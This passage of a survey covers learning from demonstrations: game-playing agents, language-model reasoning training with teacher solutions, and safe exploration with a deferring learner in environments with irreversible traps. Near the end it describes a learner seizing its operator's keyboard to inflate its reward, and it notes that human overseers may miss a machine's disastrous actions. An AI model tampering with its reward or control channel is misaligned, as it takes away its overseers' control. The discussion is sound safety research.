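Here a_T is the teacher's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the teacher's action has a value of 2.0 and another has 1.5, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty falls to zero once the teacher's action leads by 0.8. The learner therefore starts out pessimistic about actions the teacher did not take.

The learner then plays the game, choosing a random action 1% of the time. The penalty applies only to the teacher's data, which the learner never overwrites.

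DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than a strong learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The learner without demonstrations took 83 million steps on average to catch up. In Road Runner, where the teacher's best score was far below what programs usually reach, that learner caught up after 36 million steps, and the two then performed equally well.

The demonstrations made a more lasting difference in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored 4,740, compared with 3,706 for a learner with an exploration bonus. In Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero, it averaged 51. The learner's own practice also mattered, since DQfD beat the teacher's best score in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the teacher in every game.

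A successor called Ape-X DQfD had raised the Montezuma's Revenge score to 29,384 by 2018. Song and colleagues also use the rule of keeping the teacher's data permanently in their theory of hybrid learning.

### One demonstration and many restarts

Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one 15-minute recording to shorten the search. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and the recorded play scored 71,500.

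Their learner starts each episode from a state near the end of the recording and practises to raise the game score, not to imitate the teacher. Once at least 20% of its attempts match the teacher's score from that point on, the starting point moves back. Working backwards avoids an exponential search, as in the corridor of 20 steps. On a simple path with N steps and two actions at each, training time grows as N² instead of 2^N.

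The trained learner scored 74,500, beating the teacher by collecting more diamonds. Training took about 50 billion frames of practice on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, which was too much computation for Salimans and Chen to repeat the run. When the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

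It also requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, which a physical robot cannot do. Jump-start learning later removed this requirement by having a teacher act until the learner takes over, and it greatly helped a simulated robot arm learn to grasp objects. Other researchers dropped the demonstration instead. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) mentions Go-Explore, a 2019 method that revisits states the learner has already discovered.

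### Minecraft from online videos

There are many gameplay videos online, but they rarely show which keys the player pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of this data to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

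Cloning alone produced a weak player that made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Each episode lasted only 10 minutes, though people often need more than 20 minutes to make the pickaxe.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
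| Random network | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Policy cloned from all the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| The same policy, with further cloning on videos of early play | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| As above, but with no penalty for departing from the cloned policy | Only basic wooden items |

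People found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%. The random network failed because collecting even one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions. A learner that chooses at random whether to attack, with even odds at each step, has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of attacking 60 times in a row, or about 1 in 10¹⁸.

The last row shows that a demonstration's benefit can disappear during practice. Without the penalty, as the learner improved at chopping wood, it probably forgot skills that earn rewards only later. The penalty preserved those skills until the learner needed them.

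A later system, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds without playing the real game during training, exploring only in its own model of the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it substantially outperformed VPT's comparable agent with 100 times less data. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dreamer 4 learns a simulator from 2,500 hours of human play, clones the players, and then practises inside the simulator.

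### Learning without a teacher

The strongest evidence against the need for demonstrations comes from Go. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that early versions of AlphaGo first imitated 100,000 amateur games and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from self-play. In three days it had invented strategies unknown to human players. DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

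The score shows that a learner can greatly exceed human play without learning from human games. It does not measure the effect of removing those games, because the two programs also differed in design. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes the method as using no human data and no knowledge beyond the rules.

Go is well suited to learning through self-play. Every finished game has a winner, so even two random players produce a useful reward, whereas a combination lock gives none before the first success. The opponent also improves as the learner does. Losing a game does no harm, and the program can play as many games as its computers allow.

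Minecraft is a harder case because its rewards are rare. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds there from scratch, without human data. It learns a model of the environment and practises inside that model. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the task found diamonds within 100 million steps.

DreamerV3 therefore managed without a teacher in the game where VPT's random network had failed. However, DreamerV3 used simplified controls, including single actions for crafting, whereas VPT had to drag items around the screen with a mouse. Baker and colleagues note that human controls make exploration drastically harder. DreamerV3's success still shows that one learner's failure without demonstrations does not prove that demonstrations are necessary, because a better learning algorithm or an easier set of actions may also solve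 the problem.

DeepSeek made a similar comparison with language models. Its R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but that its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. R1 was first trained on thousands of curated examples written in a readable, conversational style. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), these examples were also meant to reduce instability early in training.

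In this case, examples were not necessary for learning to reason, and they mainly made the answers more readable. R1 also went through later stages of training on about 800,000 selected examples, so comparing it with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of the first few thousand. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

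### When every sampled answer is wrong

In this kind of training, the language model is the learner, not an estimate of an environment. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If 1 of 16 answers is correct, it gets 1 − 1/16 = 15/16 and each wrong answer gets −1/16. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

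Suppose the learner answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct is

1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016.

Only about one group in 625 produces an update. If the question comes up once per pass through the training set, the learner needs 625 passes on average to see its first success. Even a 50% chance of at least one success in a group would require about 6,900 samples.

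Such questions are common. Qu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, solved fewer than half the problems in one mathematics collection when given 32 attempts at each.

They also tried exploration alone. Giving the learner a bonus for less predictable tokens made its text increasingly random and did not make more questions solvable. R-max's optimism would also be impractical here, because nearly every long piece of text is a state the learner has never visited. Adding easier questions did not help either. The learner improved at those but made slower progress on the hard ones, an effect called ray interference.

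### A teacher's solution among the samples

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which adds a correct solution to every group. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote these solutions in advance.

1. The learner writes seven answers to a question, and the algorithm adds the teacher's solution as the eighth.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each of the eight rewards. If all seven of the learner's answers are wrong, the teacher's solution gets 7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8. If all seven are right, every difference is zero and the learner does not imitate.
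3. The learner updates its policy, with extra weight on the teacher's unlikely tokens.

The third step corrects a bias towards what the learner already knows. If the learner assigns probability p to a token from the teacher, the basic update is proportional to p(1 − p). The update for a token with p = 0.01 is therefore about 1/25 of the update for one with p = 0.5, although the first token is more likely to be new to the learner. LUFFY multiplies the update by 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which makes it slightly larger for the token with p = 0.01 than for the one with p = 0.5.

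On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1 when trained with LUFFY and 45.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference was larger for a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, on hard questions. Its training reward fell to zero without the teacher but rose steadily with LUFFY.

Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY beat the simpler procedure of imitating the solutions first and then using reinforcement learning, which scored 48.2. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced that result to faulty software. A widely used training library processed each batch of examples in parts, but because of an error the learner updated from only the first part. A second, smaller error weighted answers of different lengths incorrectly. Both errors weakened the imitation stage in the comparison.

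With the errors fixed, imitation alone scored 52.2, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the score was still 55.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage procedure averaged 43.7 on five tests, compared with 14.4 for LUFFY.

The correction undermines the case for mixing the teacher's solutions with the learner's samples but strengthens the case for demonstrations. After imitation, the learner already produces many correct answers when reinforcement learning starts, so it seldom faces a group of samples that are all wrong. Limozin and colleagues did not test whether mixing would add anything after a proper imitation stage.

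### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the learner only the beginning of a solution. This resembles Salimans and Chen's restarts, except that the learner starts from a few lines of mathematics instead of a game state.

1. Qu and colleagues select questions that the learner fails in all of 128 attempts.
2. For each question, they try beginnings of different lengths from a written solution, often a human one, and keep the shortest that leads to at least one success. If none does, they use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
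3. The learner trains on equal numbers of questions with and without these beginnings. It learns from its own continuations, and never to reproduce the teacher's words.

The table gives success rates without any help, on the hard training questions and on a separate competition, HMMT 2025.

| Training | Hard questions, 1 attempt | Hard questions, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
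| Reinforcement learning on hard questions | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE on hard questions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with 1,000 easy questions added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy questions added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made progress on the hard questions, so 128 failures did not mean success was impossible. The teacher's help made the largest difference when easy questions competed with the hard ones during training.

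Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with partial solutions carries over to unaided answers because the learner goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, and so practises from states closer to the original question. To test this, they told the learner not to repeat or rephrase anything in the partial solution. It then solved more questions with the partial solution but did worse without it.

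Imitation hurt in these experiments, although it worked very well for Limozin and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the form of the demonstrations. Human solutions differ greatly from a language model's reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's long solutions are closer to it. Qu and colleagues' learner had also already been trained to follow instructions and reason, and imitation could disrupt that training. They could not get LUFFY to train stably on the human solutions either.

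The text that guides the learner can also come from other sources. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the beginnings of correct answers from earlier runs, and it too never trains the learner to reproduce them. *KnowRL* (2026) describes methods that replace partial solutions with general principles, and another in which the learner reads a solution and writes its own hints.

### Help only after failure

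Several methods from 2026 use the teacher only when every unaided sample fails, much like the 2010 method of Walsh and colleagues. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of the solution on the next pass and accepts the resulting answer only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model reads the solution and one of the failed answers, then writes a hint aimed at the mistake. For tasks that take many actions, *Agent-G²* (2026) draws the length of the teacher's opening at random from a distribution based on results for similar tasks.

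The gains can be modest on the hardest questions. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) used 595 mathematics problems on which all 64 initial samples had failed. Averaged over three runs, its method had a success rate of 10.0% within 16 attempts, compared with 7.0% for ordinary GRPO.

*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICO, in which a teacher and a learner write an answer together. The teacher is another language model, which can read a correct solution. At each token, the algorithm lists each model's most likely choices, keeps only the tokens on both lists, and samples one in proportion to the learner's probabilities. Suppose the learner gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the second and third are also on the teacher's list. The algorithm then picks the second with probability 0.75 and the third with 0.25.

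If the shared tokens have too little probability under the learner's policy, the algorithm lengthens the teacher's list. If that fails, the learner chooses alone. A correct joint answer replaces one of the learner's eight wrong answers. This gave a correct answer to up to 80% of the groups that had none.

Wang and colleagues compared PICO with LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and ReLIFT. In Prefix-RFT, the learner continues from parts of the teacher's solutions. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with imitation on hard questions. The first two columns show averages over six tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and the third covers simulated household tasks and science experiments.

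| Method | Reasoning, 4 billion parameters | Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no teacher | 27.9 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| LUFFY | 29.8 | 33.6 | 69.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 25.5 | 31.5 | 69.1 |
| ReLIFT | 23.2 | 31.7 | Not tested |
| PICO | 32.0 | 35.4 | 74.3 |

On the reasoning tests, two of the four methods with a teacher did worse than GRPO without one, so access to correct solutions does not guarantee an improvement. PICO gained less when the teacher wrote the rescue answers alone. The smaller model's average on the four mathematics tests fell from 37.2 to 33.8, only about one point above GRPO. The comparison leaves out imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which had beaten LUFFY by a wide margin in April 2026, so it does not show which method is best.

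### Speed, final performance and dependence on the teacher

Demonstrations that suit the learner usually speed up early training. The reduction in total effort looks smaller once the teacher's work is counted, such as the gameplay from VPT's paid players or the computing needed to produce DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

How much demonstrations affect final performance depends mainly on whether the learner would find rewards without them. In Go, the learner finds them by itself, so the human games were unnecessary. In Minecraft with human controls, or on questions far beyond a weak language model, demonstrations can determine whether learning starts at all. A better learner may find rewards on a task where another did not. The language-model comparisons above that measure the teacher's effect used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may fail on fewer questions.

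Most of these learners no longer need the teacher after training, but none of the systems has a bound on how much help it needs before then. LUFFY includes a teacher's solution in every group, and POPE supplies partial solutions for half of its hard training examples throughout. PICO's requests should become rarer as the learner improves, but no theorem limits their number the way the TI bound does for the 2011 protocol. Yan and colleagues prove that a version of LUFFY's updates converges, though possibly to a poor policy. PICO's formal limit is on how far each joint token choice departs from the learner's own probabilities. Qu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for POPE.

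Waiting until every sample has failed is also a crude way to decide when to ask. Eight failures don't show whether the learner would solve the question in its next hundred attempts or never solve it. The rule is tolerable because a wrong answer to a mathematics question wastes only computing time, and the learner can always try the question again.

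## 2019 and 2020: deferring to a teacher where mistakes are permanent

A delivery cart that drives off a quay cannot try again, unlike a language model that gets a mathematics question wrong. Most of the theorems described so far either assume the learner gets a fresh start after each failure or do not count permanent losses. A learner in an environment with traps and no resets needs a stronger guarantee, which requires outside knowledge.

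### Two environments with the actions swapped

Kosoy (2019) gives a short argument for this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. A learner has two actions, a and b. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is. Action b takes it to a second state, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that the effects of a and b are swapped.

Before its first action, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it chooses a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, and one of these is at least 1/2. Over 10,000 steps, it therefore loses about 5,000 or more on average in one of the two environments. The loss doubles if the number of steps doubles, so the regret is linear. No algorithm can avoid this, because the first action determines whether the learner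 falls into the trap. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps it choose, since optimism rates both untried actions equally high and pessimism rates both equally low.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner cannot ignore an untried action, because it might lead to high reward forever, but cannot risk trying it either, since it might lead to low reward forever.

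Researchers usually obtain guarantees by assuming that every state stays reachable from every other, by resetting the learner after each episode, or by ignoring the losses it has already incurred. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a learner that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

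### Why becoming optimal is dangerous

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even the much weaker goal of asymptotic optimality leads to disaster. The paper allows any environment where a program could compute the probabilities of what happens next, even if they depend on the whole history. A learner is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still possible from its current position. A learner stuck in a trap can therefore satisfy the definition.

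Suppose such a learner has pressed a button five times and never presses it again. Some possible environment would have produced the same observations so far but would give the maximum reward forever after a sixth press. In that environment, the learner's policy would stay worse than the best one, so the learner would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and to any computable plan of action in any situation that keeps recurring, so the learner must try every such plan infinitely often.

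If each attempt at one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the learner, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the learner. When the event is the learner's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation. A once-capable agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

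The proof assumes that the learner's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, since a learner that expected near-maximal reward forever could safely stop exploring. But all existing asymptotically optimal algorithms try everything even when this assumption fails.

A learner that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the first of two actions always earns 1/2. The second earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the learner initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. If a try at step 100 fails, however, the learner sees only a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever earn 1. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the learner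 stops trying the second action and may never get the higher reward.

People accept the same compromise. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

### Kosoy's delegating learner

If a person can perform a task, someone already knows how to avoid its traps. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so Kosoy has the learner get it during the task from a teacher, whom she calls the advisor.

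The learner can delegate to the teacher in addition to taking ordinary actions. When it delegates, the teacher chooses an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the learner had chosen it, and the learner observes both the action and the next state. There are no resets, and regret is measured against a policy that is optimal from the start, so it includes the full loss from entering a trap.

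The teacher must meet two conditions in every state.

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run. A cart's teacher may drive into a ditch that the cart can leave again, but it may never drive off the quay.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

A teacher can meet both conditions and still perform badly. If there are five actions and all are safe, a teacher who chooses at random meets them for any ε below 0.2. A learner that always delegated would do just as badly, so it has to learn when to act for itself.

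The learner knows the rewards and starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies the effects of actions and how likely the teacher is to choose each action. The learner first assigns every hypothesis probability 1/N and then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
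2. Before each step, it tests whether the policy's action is safe. The action passes if, under every remaining hypothesis, the teacher has some chance of taking it in this state. The learner takes an action that passes and queries the teacher otherwise.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the teacher's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the test until the interval ends, and queries the teacher when no action passes.

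The safety test works because the teacher never enters a trap, so any action it sometimes takes must be safe. The learner doesn't have to see the teacher take the action, as long as the teacher has some chance of taking it under every remaining hypothesis.

This solves the swapped-actions problem. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, one for each environment, and under each the teacher always takes the safe action. The learner picks the first hypothesis and plans to take a. Under the second hypothesis the teacher would never take a, so the action fails the test and the learner queries the teacher. If the teacher takes a, this single query is enough to rule out the second hypothesis, and a passes the test from then on.

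A less decisive teacher takes longer to learn from. Suppose there is also a harmless but unrewarding action, "wait", and the teacher waits 90% of the time under both hypotheses. Only the other 10% of its choices reveal which environment the learner is in, so the learner needs ten queries on average.

The fourth step lets the learner take calculated risks. Without it, a far-fetched hypothesis could make an action fail the test until the learner saw the teacher take it. The step can also make the learner discard the true hypothesis, but the chance of this is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

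### Regret and queries in Kosoy's theorem

The number of queries is limited because each one is informative. When the planned action fails the test, the hypotheses under which the teacher never takes it have a combined probability of at least η. The hypothesis the learner is following also has a probability of at least η, and under it the teacher takes the action with probability greater than ε, so the teacher's choice helps distinguish these hypotheses. Kosoy proves that each query reduces the entropy of the learner's beliefs by at least order ηε on average. The entropy starts at ln N, so as long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, the expected number of queries is of order ln N/(ηε).

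The learner's regret is at most a constant times the sum of four terms. Regret here is the loss as a fraction of the maximum possible reward, averaged over the N hypotheses. |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how much harm a mistake can do when it isn't fatal.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The learner may discard the true hypothesis |
| t/T | The learner may end an interval in a poor position for its next plan |
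| √((1−γ)·T·ln N/η) | The learner may follow a false hypothesis for a whole interval |
| ((1−γ)·T·ln N/η²)·(1/ε + \|A\|) | Queries interrupt the learner's plan |

A higher threshold reduces the number of queries but makes the learner more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of plan but more time spent on bad plans. Kosoy balances these effects by letting the threshold η shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4) and the interval length T grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4), so that all four terms shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4).

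The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. The total regret is therefore of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), and the number of queries is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000 steps. If we ignore all factors except γ, η is 0.1, T is 10 and each of the four terms is 0.1, so the regret is 1,000 out of a possible 10,000, with 10 queries. Over a horizon of 100 million steps, the regret would be 1% of the maximum, with 100 queries.

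These figures leave out a large factor. For the true environment, whichever of the N it is, Kosoy's bound on the lost fraction is a constant times

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1) · (1−γ)]^(1/4).

With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 0 (the most favourable value), the bracket without the factor 1−γ is about 28 million, and its fourth root is 72.5. For γ = 0.9999, the bound on the lost fraction is then 7.25 instead of 0.1, which is uninformative because the fraction cannot exceed 1. Even if the unknown constant is 1, the bound becomes meaningful only when the horizon exceeds 28 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed about 55 trillion steps. The figure for queries rises similarly, from 10 to about 3,800.

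Part of the bound's size comes from converting an average into a guarantee for each hypothesis. A small average loss could come entirely from one hypothesis, so Kosoy multiplies the bound by N. She expects other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions, and leaves them to future work.

The limit on queries also holds only with high probability. If the learner discards the true hypothesis, the theorem no longer limits how often the learner asks the teacher. The learner has to set η and T in advance for a particular discount factor, so it can't keep the same settings over a longer horizon.

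The safety test works only if the teacher's probability of entering a trap is exactly zero, and no amount of observation can establish that about a person. Suppose a human driver has a one-in-a-million chance of steering off the quay. The true hypothesis then gives this action a nonzero probability, so the action can pass the test. If the learner is following a false hypothesis under which the quay is a shortcut, it may drive into the water.

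### Rollouts instead of a teacher's choices

Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of help in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. Their learner specifies a policy and asks for rollouts (sample runs of that policy), but only when it needs the information.

After T steps, the learner's "active regret" is of order √T in a large class of environments with traps, and the rollouts it requests total about log T steps. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the regret is 100 and the rollouts total about 9 steps. Kosoy's figures for the same horizon are 1,000 and 10. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two theorems measure regret differently and both hide other factors. Plaut and colleagues note that Maillard and colleagues' bound depends on an environment-specific parameter and grows linearly with the number of states.

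Kosoy's method also requires a teacher who knows which actions are safe, and sometimes which are best. In Maillard and colleagues' method, whoever supplies the rollouts doesn't need to know this, because the learner chooses the policy. But that policy may lead into a trap, so the rollouts have to take place somewhere a disaster does no lasting harm, such as an accurate simulator. Kosoy's method is meant for tasks that can't be simulated accurately enough. In experiments on small grid worlds, Maillard and colleagues' learner did better than R-max and UCRL, another optimistic algorithm.

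### A learner that leaves exploration to its teacher

Kosoy's learner needs a short list of hypotheses about a finite environment. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee for environments that may never return to the same state. The learner assigns some probability to every computable environment and to each of a set of policies the teacher, whom they call the mentor, might follow.

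Mentee never explores on its own. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the teacher by following the teacher for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the teacher choose the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability that it defers to the teacher approaches zero. In the limit, its policy is at least as good as the teacher's and may be better.

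Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that entered a trap could not leave and lost 30 points on every later step. The teacher avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its teacher and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee queried the teacher on about 6.7% of steps.

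This makes only exploration safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it is greedy, and if its beliefs generalize badly to a new situation, it may destroy itself pursuing a reward that does not exist. The delivery cart's learner made the same kind of mistake when it went through the back gate.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the greedy part with pessimism. Its learner also starts with some belief in each of a large, possibly infinite, set of models, and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. A setting β between 0 and 1 determines how pessimistic the learner is.

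Before each action, the learner ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds each policy's lowest value under any of these models and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. Values range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the cart can take its usual road or a shortcut across a bridge, and the learner is considering three main models.

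| Model | Probability | Value of the usual road | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The bridge is slow to cross | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The bridge collapses | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | | |

With β = 0.8, the learner only has to include the first two models. The worst values are 0.70 for the usual road and 0.75 for the shortcut, so the cart takes the shortcut. With β = 0.9, the learner also has to include the third model. The worst values are then 0.60 for the road and 0 for the shortcut, so the cart stays on the road. A learner that averaged over the three models would take the shortcut across the bridge, despite a 10% chance of losing everything.

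Such a learner would rarely try anything new, so it needs the teacher to show it what else is possible. To decide whether to query, it draws one model of the environment and one policy for the teacher at random from its beliefs. Let X be the value of that policy in that model, and let Y be the worst-case value of the learner's own best plan. The learner also draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It queries the teacher if

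X > Y + Z,

or if Y = 0.

In the example with β = 0.9, Y is 0.60. If X is 0.90, the learner queries the teacher whenever Z is below 0.30, which happens with 15% probability. If X is 0.60 or less, it does not query. The learner therefore tends to query when the teacher might earn much more than the learner's own cautious plan would.

The second condition applies when every plan might end in complete disaster. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so a value of 0 occurs only in the learner's imagined disasters. This ensures the condition applies only finitely often.

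### Three guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the teacher's true policy are among the possibilities the learner considers, and they prove three results.

- With probability 1, the value of the learner's policy approaches at least the value of the teacher's.
- With probability 1, the chance of a query at each step approaches zero.
- For a wide class of events, as β approaches 1, it becomes arbitrarily likely that the learner will never be the one to cause the event for the first time.

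The reasoning behind the first two results is similar to the 2010 argument about valid traces. Suppose that under some plausible combination of environment and teacher, the achievable value stayed much higher than the learner's. The learner would then keep querying the teacher with non-negligible probability, and the teacher's actions would either confirm the higher value or make the combination implausible. If they confirmed it, the learner's worst-case estimate for the teacher's policy would rise, and the learner could switch to that policy.

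The learner can also outperform the teacher. In one example, the teacher tosses a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, an average of 0.75. The learner eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, so pessimism doesn't limit it to copying the teacher.

The first result does not make the learner safe, because it compares the two policies from the learner's current position. A learner already in a trap would match a teacher placed in the same trap. Plaut and colleagues therefore group it with results that do not count earlier mistakes against the learner. Any protection against traps has to come from the third result.

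### Avoiding what has never happened

The proof of the third result uses a hypothetical copy of the true environment that behaves identically until the event happens, after which every reward is 0. Before the event, the copy and the true environment fit the learner's observations equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

The models the learner leaves out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so it always includes any model whose probability is greater than 1 − β. While the copy is included, any plan that triggers the event has a worst-case value of 0. The learner chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one and otherwise queries the teacher, so it does not trigger the event in either case.

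The remaining danger is that misleading observations may reduce the probability of the truth, and of the copy along with it. A standard inequality for martingales limits this. The chance that the probability of the truth ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If w is the copy's initial probability, the chance that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

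If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to limit this chance to 1%. With β = 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 10,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it. This is the main attraction of the result, because nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. But the result depends on several conditions.

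The set of models must contain both the true environment and the copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must then be able to detect the event within similar limits from the history of actions, observations and rewards.

The designers also have to trust the teacher. The theorem does not cover the teacher's actions, and once the event has happened, the theorem no longer covers the learner repeating it. But the teacher does not have to recognize danger. A person might never carry out a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions yet fail to notice a machine doing so, in which case a safeguard that relied on the person to intervene would fail.

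Finally, β has to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on w. Designers can't calculate w for an event they haven't thought of, so they can't check whether their β is close enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act for a long initial period. The observations from that period could make the truth much more probable before the learner takes over, which would also raise w.

One consequence is similar to Kosoy's safety test. The event can be that the learner takes an action the teacher would never take. The teacher never causes this event, so with β close enough to 1, the learner probably never does either, if a program can work out which actions those are.

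Cohen and Hutter also describe a learner whose reward is a number that an operator types on a keyboard. Under one model, the reward is whatever number is entered, no matter who enters it, so seizing the keyboard would yield a very high reward. Under another, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary learner might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic learner that includes both models uses the lower of their two values for seizing the keyboard, which is presumably small because the seizure would not satisfy the operator. They present this only as an informal argument and warn against relying on it.

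### No practical algorithm and no query budget

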